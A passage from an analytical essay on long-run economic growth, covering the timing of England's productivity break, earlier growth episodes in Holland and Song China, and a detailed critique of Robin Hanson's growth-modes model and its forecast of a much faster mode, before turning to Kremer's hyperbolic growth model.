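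| Bouscasse and colleagues, simplest model | Productivity | 0% (before 1600), 0.4% (1600–1810), 1.9% (after 1810) |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, fuller model | Productivity | 0% (before 1600), 0.2% (1600–1800), 0.5% (1810–1860) |

For judging whether technological progress sped up, the fuller model's productivity estimate of 5% a decade is probably too low. The model counts much of the effect of steam power as "structural change" instead of productivity, though steam power is technology by any ordinary definition. But the 16% estimate is too high, because it assumes that land limited production as much in 1860 as it had a century earlier.

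The estimated size of the break has also changed between drafts. The 2021 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by "a rapid acceleration". A later version, Bouscasse and colleagues (2023), put it at 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. Each revision has kept 1600 as the date when growth began, and that date also holds up with other wage series, population figures and estimates of days worked.

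The main weakness of this result is its reliance on wages. The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, and the standard wage series covers only unskilled building workers, a small part of the workforce. Gregory Clark built an alternative series from wages, rents and returns on capital, in which English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That is hard to believe, since Robert Allen found that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself called some of the swings in his series "quite inexplicable" unless they were measurement errors.

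The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also imprecise. The fuller model's margin of error runs from a fall of 1% a decade to a rise of 1%. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, well inside that range. We therefore can't tell from England's records whether productivity stagnated in the Middle Ages or grew very slowly, as a theory of gradual acceleration would predict.

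### Growth that did not last

Several earlier economies did as well as eighteenth-century Britain for a time. Income per person in Holland rose from $1,454 in 1500 to $2,662 in 1600, or 0.6% a year, faster than English income grew in either of the next two centuries. The Dutch drained land, built ships cheaply, burned peat and ran much of Europe's carrying trade. They were still rich in 1800, but their income per person, at $2,609, was slightly lower than in 1600.

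Northern Italy reached $1,716 in 1400 but had fallen to $1,336 by 1800. Iraq was at $920 in the eighth century, at the height of the Islamic economy. This was above the Roman estimates, but it had dropped to $680 by 1150.

Song China (960 to 1279) had perhaps the most impressive technology of any economy before the eighteenth century. Its ironmasters smelted with coal, its printers used movable type, its merchants paid with paper money, and its farmers planted rice that ripened early enough for a second crop. Population grew to around 100 million by 1100, but income per person fluctuated at a high level under the Northern Song with no lasting upward trend. These income figures come from a 2018 reconstruction by Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li, which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) uses for China. Better methods mostly fed more people, as Malthus would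 have expected. Income per person later declined under the Qing and was about $600 by 1820.

The historian Jack Goldstone calls such episodes "efflorescences". They are hard to reconcile with a strict Malthusian account, in which population growth should quickly erase any gain in income. Bouscasse and colleagues found that England's population responded very slowly to changes in income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and the population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague. A modest run of inventions could therefore keep people well off for several generations before wages fell back.

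This makes it hard to recognise a lasting acceleration while it is happening. An observer in 1750 had little reason to think that England's growth differed in kind from Holland's two centuries earlier. The difference appeared after 1800, when Britain's growth rose further instead of fading, and then spread to other countries.

### Why the world's break is hard to date

World product grew by 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, several times its average since 1000, but industry had little to do with it. Britain produced only about 5% of world output in 1820, so even a rise of 1.5 percentage points in its growth rate would have added less than 0.1 points to world growth. Population growth accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the growth in world product over those 120 years.

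Much of that population growth took place in China. In Maddison's figures, China's population rose from 138 million in 1700 to 381 million in 1820, which was more than half of the world's increase. Other historians put the 1700 figure higher, which would make the rise less steep. The Qing dynasty brought a long peace after the wars of the mid-seventeenth century. Farmers settled hills and frontier regions, helped by maize and sweet potatoes, which grow on slopes and in poor soils where rice and wheat do badly.

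These crops came from the Americas, as did the potato and cassava. After 1492, ships carried them to Europe, Africa and Asia, where in many places they yielded more calories per hectare than the crops farmers already grew. In a 2011 study, the economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian compared regions suited to potatoes with regions that were not, and attributed about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900 to the potato. The exchange also brought European diseases to the Americas, which killed most of the population there in the sixteenth century. This lowered the world total for 1600, so some of the later growth was a recovery.

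The spread of crops gave a one-time increase in the number of people the land could support. Farmers in the Andes had domesticated the potato thousands of years earlier, so Irish and Chinese farmers were adopting old technology. As with the spread of early farming, this gain looks like faster growth in the world figures. It fills in the gap between slow medieval growth and fast industrial growth, so world product appears to go through a long, gradual acceleration from about 1500. Income per person shows no such early acceleration, but a break after 1820.

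### One event or several?

Some explanations of the Industrial Revolution imply a single trigger, while others imply a long build-up. The timing of productivity growth fits poorly with one popular candidate for the trigger, the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account, made property secure. In their simplest model, Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity grew 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, with no jump after 1688.

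In Allen's account, trade enriched England in the seventeenth century, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The boom raised wages, and a large coal industry developed. By the eighteenth century, labour in Britain was expensive and energy was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. The spinning jenny could be profitable in Britain even though it would have lost money in countries with lower wages. The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines. Engineers gradually improved them until they were worth using where coal was expensive, which helps explain why industry took decades to spread.

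Joel Mokyr stresses the supply of ideas. Many Europeans came to believe that science could improve everyday life, and print and scientific societies put scholars in touch with craftsmen. His explanation centres on "useful knowledge", which includes an understanding of why a technique works. People who lack it can stumble on a good method but soon run out of ways to improve it, which would explain why earlier spells of invention faded. Allen and Mokyr can both be right, since high wages gave people a reason to invent and knowledge gave them the means.

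Both accounts describe changes that took a century or more, but gradual changes can produce a rise in growth that looks sudden. Suppose new industries make up 2% of an economy's output and grow by 4% a year, while everything else grows by 0.3%. The whole economy grows by less than 0.4% a year at first and by only 0.7% after fifty years. After a hundred years, the new industries make up nearly half of output and the economy grows by 2% a year. Growth has risen fivefold, although neither part's growth rate has changed. In a record with one figure every few centuries, this rise would look like a single jump.

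## How does Robin Hanson describe history as a series of growth modes?

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* describes two million years of history as a series of takeovers in which a small, fast-growing part of the economy comes to dominate a large, slow-growing one. A growth mode is Hanson's term for a long period in which one way of producing sets a roughly constant growth rate. He finds three: hunting, farming and industry.

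### The data

Other researchers had drawn exponential curves beside graphs of population, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted a sequence of such curves to the data. David Roodman writes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that Hanson was also the first to study economic output over such a long span, since earlier work had used population.

The May 2000 revision of Hanson's paper uses 54 estimates of world product, most of them from Brad DeLong's series. DeLong calls his long-run numbers "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson replaced the three oldest points, which came from Deevey, with the estimates for 2 million and 750,000 BCE. He has only those two points for more than 99% of the period.

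Hanson measures world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence. For foragers and early farmers, this number is close to the actual population, but for a rich modern country it is many times larger.

DeLong's preferred series also multiplies growth since 1800 by four, to allow for better and more varied goods. In a draft from March 2000, Hanson called this factor "somewhat arbitrary" and tried a version of the series without it. The adjustment alarmed the programmer Hal Finney, who quoted the draft on a mailing list. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, wondered whether it made sense to estimate world product over millennia at all. Spread evenly over two centuries, a factor of four adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, so the modern economy appears to grow faster in Hanson's fits than in ordinary statistics.

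### Four exponentials added together

Hanson's simplest model adds four terms, each growing at a constant rate:

world product = A₁ × 2^(t/230,000) + A₂ × 2^(t/860) + A₃ × 2^(t/58) + A₄ × 2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, the A's set the size of each term at the starting date, and the numbers under t are doubling times. Hanson chose all eight values to minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. Using logarithms makes a 10% error count equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950. Otherwise, the much larger output of the last few decades would dominate the fit.

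The term that doubles every 230,000 years is the largest until about 4700 BCE, when the term that doubles every 860 years overtakes it. The 58-year term becomes the largest in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. The model's average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. Most of the remaining error comes from swings in world product lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

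An error of 1.8% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Estimates of ancient population can be wrong by a factor of two, so a curve can follow them closely and still be far from what happened. The close fit is evidence that four exponentials can describe DeLong's series, which depends partly on his assumptions about income.

Hanson can easily name three of the terms, but he marks the 58-year term with two question marks. A model without it fits visibly worse. The term seems to slow the change from farming to industry, because a plain sum moves between two exponentials too abruptly. The historical record gives little reason to treat it as a separate mode, since most of the world's growth in the eighteenth century came from rising population, not industry.

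### A formula for sudden and gradual change

To do without the unexplained term, Hanson replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a formula that economists use to combine inputs such as labour and machines:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old mode is x, the new mode is y, and the power a controls how they combine. With a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. For three modes, Hanson first combines hunting with farming using one power, then combines the result with industry using another.

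The power determines how suddenly growth changes. Differentiating the formula shows that total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). Suppose the old mode has stopped growing and the new one grows by 10% a year. The whole economy then grows at these rates:

| Size of the new mode relative to the old | Power 2.4 | Power 1 (plain sum) | Power 0.094 |
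|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| One tenth | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Equal | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Ten times | 10.0% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| A hundred times | 10.0% | 9.9% | 6.1% |

With a power of 2.4, the new mode has almost no effect on growth until it is nearly as large as the old one, and then growth jumps. With a power of 0.094, the new mode affects growth while it is still tiny, but it takes a very long time before it alone determines the growth rate.

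If the power were infinite, the switch would be instant. As the power approaches zero, the transition never ends and growth stays halfway between the two rates. Hanson writes that the rates would add up at zero, but the weights show that they average. With a negative power, the whole economy eventually grows at the slower mode's rate.

The table gives Hanson's fitted modes, with an earlier period of animal brain growth that he includes for comparison.

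| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode | Doublings of output | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

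Hanson counts a mode's doublings of output by comparing world product at the end of the mode with what the earlier modes would have produced without it. Farming's 7.6 doublings mean an increase of about 190 times, and hunting's 8.9 about 480 times. Hanson rounds these results in the abstract of the December 2000 version, writing that each mode multiplied output by "a factor of a few hundred" and grew a hundred times faster than the one before.

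The data only weakly support Hanson's preference for the CES model. Both models have eight adjustable parameters, and the CES model's squared error is only 8.5% smaller. The main attraction of the CES model is that every term has a recognisable name.

The March draft, which Hanson fitted using Deevey's figures, gives some idea of how firm the numbers are. As Finney quotes it, the CES model then had two hunting modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. Farming doubled every 908 years and industry every 6.3, almost exactly as in May. The hunting estimates therefore depend heavily on which guesses about early population one accepts, but the farming and industry estimates do not. Both fits used the same figures for the last 12,000 years, though, so an error in those would affect both equally.

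### How hunting, farming and industry combined

Hanson reads the powers as evidence about how each new growth mode affected the old one. If people can devote 100 units of effort to the old mode, the new one or a mixture, and each unit adds one unit to x or y, then using only one mode gives an output of 100 at any power. An even split gives 67 at a power of 2.4, 100 at a power of 1 and about 80,000 at a power of 0.094.

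At the high power, mixing two modes wastes effort. This fits farming and hunting, which competed for the same land and labour, since a family cannot hunt deer in a forest it has cleared for wheat. At the low power, each mode makes the other far more productive. This fits farming and industry, since better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

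Economists usually describe such relations by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In Hanson's formula it equals 1/(1 − a), or about 1.1 for farming and industry. If it were below 1, the scarce input would limit output. Because it is slightly above 1, farming and industry are only loosely complements, and slow progress in farming cannot hold industry back for ever. The power of 2.4 for farming and hunting is outside the range economists normally allow, because it makes it better to use one input alone.

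In the fitted model, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, centred on 4856 BCE. This sharp start is doubtful because the population totals for those millennia are mostly assumptions, which can hardly establish how sudden the change was.

Hanson later moved away from the idea of a sharp transition. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he expects the change from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the change from farming to industry. He writes that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until it nearly reached the full farming-era rate about 5,000 years ago, much as it accelerated between 1600 and 1900.

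If the growth rate had risen by a constant percentage each year over those 95,000 years, from Hanson's forager rate to his farmer rate, the population would have multiplied almost 500,000 times. Even with 20 million people alive 5,000 years ago, there would have been only about 40 at the start, which is implausibly few. Growth must therefore have stayed close to the forager rate for most of that time and accelerated mainly near the end.

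### How a new mode could begin

According to Hanson, very few of the thousands of large changes in economic history mattered to the long-run growth rate. The rest either made little difference or were bound to happen at about the time and scale they did.

Some part of the economy is usually growing much faster than the whole, but this rarely lasts. A maker of a popular new product can double its sales every year while few people own one, but its growth slows once most people do. In Hanson's terms, the size of the total economy limits the fast sector. Very occasionally, a fast sector changes the rest of the economy so deeply that the sector can keep up its pace as it gets bigger, and total growth rises to match.

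Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A city of specialised craftsmen, for example, needs enough farmers nearby to feed it. He also suggests a version in which finding a new mode depends partly on chance, and a larger economy tends to find one sooner because it makes more attempts. In both versions, a transition happens when the economy reaches roughly a certain size, whatever the date.

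Neither fitted formula contains such a threshold. Every mode exists from the beginning in both formulas but starts out too small to notice. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that this means the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. He adds that a sum of exponentials would follow from a standard system of linear growth equations, but that Hanson doesn't use this to justify his model.

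The objection is right about the formulas, and extending the farming term back in time shows the limits of taking them literally. In 10,000 BCE the term is about 2% of the hunting term, equivalent to some 80,000 people, which is high for a date when hardly anyone farmed. It falls to one person around 25,000 BCE and to a fraction of a person before that. Hanson's threshold explanation avoids these absurd results, but he has described it only in words and has not fitted it to the data.

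### What might distinguish industry

If a new mode starts small and grows at a steady rate, some activity should already have been growing at the modern rate before the Industrial Revolution. Hanson looked for activities that doubled every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. He considers science the best candidate, based on de Solla Price's counts of journals. Journals and scientific societies doubled roughly every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, and journals later doubled every 15 years.

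He therefore suggests that the essential change was in how knowledge spreads. Among farmers, seeds and tools passed from place to place through people who did similar work. In the newer system, specialists exchange ideas with others in the same subject, wherever they live, so a chemist in Edinburgh could learn more from a chemist in Paris than from her neighbours.

Hanson says that the matching growth rates support this "only weakly", and the method could hardly support it strongly. Different measures of science double every 10, 15 or 20 years, so at least one is likely to fall close to whatever rate a model produces. Cotton also grew very fast from a small start, so the same search might have picked it instead. Still, the idea fits Joel Mokyr's argument that print and scientific societies helped invention continue, whereas earlier bursts had faded.

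### Why does industry take over only in 2020?

In the CES model, industry overtakes the older mode only in 2020, well over a century after factories came to dominate the richest economies. Finney asked whether agriculture could still have been larger than industry in 2000. He also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years, or grow nearly 12% a year.

Hanson (2000) replied that halfway through a transition the economy grows at only half its final rate, so a 15-year doubling time over the previous half-century was consistent with a mode in which the economy would eventually double every 6.3 years. He also promised to look at the data on the size of agriculture. In the May revision, he concluded that much of the economy outside farming must still belong to the "old" mode.

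The date follows from the very low power. Industry's weight in the model passes 10% around 1800, reaches about 45% in 2000 and would not reach 90% until the 2230s. The change may be this slow because countries industrialised at different times, so the world average rose gradually even where each country changed quickly. But that doesn't explain the 6.3-year doubling time. Countries have grown at 10% a year or more while catching up with richer ones, but no leading economy has sustained such a rate.

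The low power also makes it hard to interpret the industry term as a real sector. In the fitted formula, the term in 1700 was less than a millionth of a billionth the size of the farming term, yet it raised world product by nearly half. No actual group of workshops or scientists was ever that small or had such an effect. The plain sum needs the unexplained 58-year term, but it fits much better with the story of a small sector that grows until it dominates.

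Growth since 2000 has also been slower than the CES model implies. Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Extending Hanson's fits over the same years gives a 2.7-fold increase for the CES model and a 2.4-fold increase for the plain sum. A quality adjustment like DeLong's would raise the measured increase to about 2.3-fold, close to the plain sum but well short of the CES model. The CES model implies growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020, a rate the world economy has reached in some years since 2000 but has not sustained.

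In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the industry mode started a few hundred years ago. He had earlier described it as only now taking over.

### Are growing brains an earlier mode?

Hanson's evidence on brains comes from fossils. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Hanson follows the convention of comparing brain volume with body volume raised to the power 2/3, so he combines the two rates like this:

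1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) ≈ 1/34

The largest animal brain doubled about every 34 million years, or some 16 times in all. Hanson includes brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until evolution produced a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. Growth in brain size therefore seems to be the relevant process before the human population began to rise.

Hanson uses past jumps in the growth rate to estimate the next one, and including brain growth also gives him a third jump to use, in addition to the changes to farming and to industry. The growth rate rose about 150 times from brains to hunting, close to the increases in the other two jumps.

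The resemblance may well be a coincidence, because world product adds up what everyone makes, while maximum brain size describes one species at a time. A brain twice as large need not produce twice as much, and the largest brains today belong to whales, which have no economy. Hanson acknowledges that brain size "does not translate very directly into world product", and he puts the 16 doublings in quotation marks. His argument for a sequence of economic modes therefore depends on hunting, farming and industry, which provide only two jumps.

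### Predicting the twentieth century from earlier data

To check his models, Hanson refitted them using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with what followed. In his series, world product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES model predicted 22-fold.

The plain sum did remarkably well, given that its 15-year term becomes the largest only in 1903, after the data end. The CES model was wrong mainly about timing. It put industry's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020, but estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

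The test is less independent than it looks, because Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he chose exponential modes and decided how many to use. Someone working in 1900 might have chosen three modes or a different kind of curve. The 37-fold increase also includes DeLong's adjustment for quality, which accounts for about a factor of two if we spread it evenly over two centuries.

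The stable doubling time is also weaker evidence than it appears. A forecaster in 1900 who had the right doubling time but a date that was off by 40 years would have underestimated average growth over the next century by about half a percentage point a year. Hanson's preferred model gave the worse forecast, and the one that came within 5% depends on a 58-year mode he cannot identify.

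## What do Hanson's past modes imply about a next one?

Hanson bases his forecast of a fourth mode on two numbers from the earlier modes: how many times faster each grew than the one before, and how much the economy grew before a faster mode replaced it. He assumes that each number is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't change over time, so the past values are samples of what the next could be.

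### From 6.3 years to two weeks

In the CES model, which Hanson prefers, the economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years (329 weeks) under industry. Growth sped up about 150 times with hunting, 250 times with farming and 140 times with industry. If the next speed-up matches one of these, the economy would then double every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks respectively, using the unrounded factors. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

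The precision comes from the choice of model. A sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, but it includes an unexplained term with a 58-year doubling time, which splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up matched one of the past ones, that model's 15-year doubling time would fall to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, an 80-fold range.

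### When would it start?

The dates depend even more on what Hanson holds constant. He first assumes that world product doubles a similar number of times in each mode. It doubled 7.6 times under farming and 8.9 times under hunting, and by 2000 it had already doubled more times than that under industry. He also tries counting only the doublings of the industry term after 2020, when it becomes the larger term. At 6.3 years each, 7.6 doublings last until about 2067.

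| Model and assumption | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| CES, same growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, same growth in the dominant term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum of exponentials, same growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

When Hanson published these dates in 2000, three of them had already passed without a new mode, including both of the CES model's dates in the first row. That model gives a future date only if he includes animal brains or treats industry as having barely begun. The second option relies on the 2020 takeover date. When fitted to data up to 1900, the model put the takeover around 2060, which would push 2067 and 2075 into the 22nd century.

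### How fast the change would be

Hanson illustrates a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, using the same CES power as for the change from farming to industry. The new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 5% to 5.3% a year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BCE and 2040. That factor is at least 40 million. The year 2041 is only an example, and Hanson says a transition starting at any other time would look very similar.

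A change as "gradual" as the Industrial Revolution could take six years because the length of a transition depends on the gap between the old and new growth rates. In the CES formula, the time for the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90% is about 4.4 divided by the product of the power and this gap. Industry's gap of 0.11 a year gives a transition of about 430 years. A mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows at a rate of nearly 16 a year, so the same power gives a transition of three years.

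Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney reposted to a mailing list in 2004, gives a year-by-year version. In it, world growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, a noticeable 8% in 2042, then 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in 2046. Growth reaches 50% only two years after the first clear sign. Hanson warned that people who lived on wages and waited for proof might not have time to find another source of income.

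### How the forecast changed

Hanson has restated the forecast many times. He announced the paper on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), giving a wide range of doubling times and a fairly near date. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he gave a narrower range with much more confidence, then toned down the wording in three further versions that year.

| Date | New mode expected | Doubling time | Strength of the claim |
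|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within 50 years or so | One month to four years | "may" |
| March 2000 | Within a century | Weeks | "should expect" |
| April 2000 | Within a century | Weeks | "likely" |
| May 2000 | Within a century | Weeks | "may" |
| December 2000 | Within a century | Days | "weakly suggests" |
| 2004 | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days | "should", if the pattern holds |
| 2008 | Overdue, or by about 2075 | A week to a month | "I expect" |

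An editor was partly responsible for the confident wording of Hanson's 2008 article. Hanson wrote on his blog that his last draft had said "may" and that the printed opening was a bit too bold.

The 2008 IEEE Spectrum article also has inconsistent arithmetic. It gives a current doubling time of 15 years and a coming speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which implies a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, but the printed range is a week to a month. That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time from the CES model, which the article doesn't mention. But the factor of 60 comes from comparing farming with growth that doubles every 15 years, so it shouldn't be applied to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

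Hanson reached a much later date when he reasoned from economics instead of extrapolating. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published in the same month as his first announcement, Hanson (1998) analysed the supply of and demand for investment capital and put a switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. Finney quoted Hanson's earlier view that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and asked how a new technology could transform growth so quickly.

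### How much can two or three transitions show?

The economic record contains only two changes of mode. If the logarithms of the speed-up factors follow a normal distribution, those two changes give a standard 95% prediction interval that extends from no speed-up to a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. Adding the change from brains to hunting narrows the interval to roughly 40 to 800 times, which implies that the next doubling time would be between a few days and two months. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on whether the growth of animal brains belongs in the same series as the growth of economies.

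Going further back doesn't settle which series is right. In the 2004 essay, Hanson put the expansion of the universe before brain growth and found a speed-up of about 300 times. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* instead puts the growth of genomes before brain growth, with a doubling time of half a billion years. Brains doubled about every 30 million years, so the speed-up in that series is only 17 times.

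The interval also treats the past factors as known, though the forager growth rate comes from a few uncertain population figures. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado doubled about every 1,700 years. If that rate were typical of foragers, farming would have sped growth up about twofold rather than 250-fold.

Industry also isn't necessarily "overdue" to end just because it has outlasted the earlier modes. Suppose that each doubling is equally likely to be a mode's last. Hunting, farming and industry have together produced about 27 doublings and two changes of mode, so the chance is about 7% per doubling. With a doubling every 20 years, the chance of a new mode within a century is roughly 30%. Two events are too few to pin this number down either, but the same history can support a much less dramatic forecast.

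### Why should the pattern hold once more?

Hanson says his conclusion holds only if a faster mode is possible, history consists of separate modes, and the next change resembles earlier ones in size and timing. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold would be about 34%. Even so, he wrote in his May 2000 summary that the world economy "will likely" see a dramatic change within a century. A later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, uses "could" instead.

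The weakest condition is probably that the next change will resemble earlier ones. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, though he thinks the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess. Hanson's idea that each mode needs an economy of a certain size could explain why transitions happen, but not why the necessary size should be a few hundred times larger each time or why growth should then speed up by a similar factor.

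Applying the rule repeatedly also leads to an impossible result. Eight doublings at 2.3 weeks each take 18 weeks. Another 150-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to under three hours, and eight of those doublings would take less than a day. The infinite series of modes would finish within about five months. Roodman points out that continuing Hanson's method in this way produces a singularity, even though each mode is exponential. Hanson rejects an infinite series as unreasonable and asks only whether there might be one more mode. But if the pattern has to break somewhere, we need a reason to think it won't break at the next step.

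Physical limits could break this pattern. Hanson accepts that the economy may already be too close to them for a faster mode to occur. Otherwise, he expects the economy to reach them within a few decades of a transition, since even a mode that doubled every two years would complete 20 doublings in 40 years. An economy that doubled every two weeks would reach them far sooner. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use today, or about 13 doublings. If output kept needing the same energy per unit, an economy doubling every 2.3 weeks would use all of it in about 30 weeks. Growing 40-million-fold by 2047 would therefore require either enormous gains in energy efficiency or energy collected beyond the Earth.

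### A test against the past

Hanson has also looked for evidence in prehistory. If a jump as large as farming had occurred about 50,000 years ago, the forager era would contain two modes, and the speed-up factors and the number of doublings per mode would change. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson therefore predicts a single forager mode whose capacity grew fairly smoothly, apart from occasional disasters, and he counts the evidence that modern behaviour emerged gradually as support.

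That evidence removes one possible objection to the model but does little to confirm it, because continuous acceleration also predicts gradual change. Stone tools fit a single smooth mode less well, since toolmaking became much more complex only after about 600,000 years ago. A reader commented below the post that the forecast of "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because most people who had read it would be dead before anyone could check it.

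### A check against recent growth

The CES model's growth rate for the 2020 crossover can now be checked. Growth should be about 5.5% a year at that point, the average of the farming rate (0.08%) and the final industry rate (11%). The table's figures for other dates use the same arithmetic, which is not Hanson's own.

The series Hanson fitted includes an adjustment for new goods of about 0.7 percentage points a year, so the measured rates need the same adjustment for a fair comparison. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, DeLong (1998) based the adjustment on his judgement that about three-quarters of world spending went on products that did not exist in 1800. The figures up to 2000 come from his adjusted series. The later ones add 0.7 points to other estimates: Roodman's finding that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a World Bank average of 2.65% for 2015 to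 2022 given in the online discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, and the International Monetary Fund's 3.5% for 2025. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | CES model | Measured growth, adjusted for new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 1960–1970 | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
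| 2000–2019 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 2015–2022 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 5.7% | 4.1% |

The World Bank figure is low partly because of the pandemic, and partly because it gives fast-growing poorer countries less weight than DeLong's method does. But even without that figure, the model gets the trend wrong. It has growth rising steadily from 1950, while in the data growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell. The fall was already visible in the series Hanson fitted, but his formula matched the level of world product closely enough to hide the mismatch in growth rates.

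This is good evidence against an industry mode approaching a 6.3-year doubling time. It doesn't refute separate modes, and the sum of exponentials, whose industry term grows by 4.6% a year, comes much closer to recent growth. It is also weak evidence about whether a new mode is coming, because in Hanson's illustration nobody would notice one until about six years before it transformed the economy.

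But the forecast of a doubling every week or two depends on the 6.3-year figure. If industry's true doubling time is 20 years, industry grows only about 45 times as fast as farming did. If the next mode then speeds up growth by a factor between 45 and farming's 250, its doubling time would be between four weeks and five months.

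## Why might growth speed up as the world economy gets larger?

The main alternative to Hanson's growth modes is continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Its supporters point to a feedback loop in which more people come up with more ideas, and better ideas allow the world to feed more people.

### More people, more ideas

Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though only one can use a particular plough at a time. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. A larger world therefore gets more from each invention, and it also has more people who might invent something.

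Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history on this point. Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, started from a formula for output:

output = A × p^α × land^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, p is the number of people, and α is a number below 1, so each extra person on the same land adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something however many other people there are, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population. He also assumed that the economy is Malthusian, so population rises until income per person is back near subsistence. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size.

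The population that matters is everyone in contact with one another, even if ideas take centuries to travel between them, so we shouldn't expect large countries to outgrow small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology from everywhere.

The model also allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the simplest version, each inventor raises technology by a given percentage. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, that amount is a smaller percentage as technology improves. The population growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but doubling the population raises the growth rate by 59% instead of 100%.

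### The algebra of hyperbolic growth

We can write the feedback as one equation for world product, Y:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

In the equation dY/dt = sY^(1+B), the left side is the amount world product (Y) gains per year, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. Each doubling of the economy multiplies this rate by 2^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size and growth is exponential. In Kremer's simplest version, B is 1.

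If B is positive, output reaches infinity at a finite date. To see why, define x = Y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as Y grows. Differentiating gives

dx/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt = −Bs

The powers of Y cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line must reach zero, and when x is zero, Y is infinite. Dividing the starting value of x by its yearly fall gives the time this takes:

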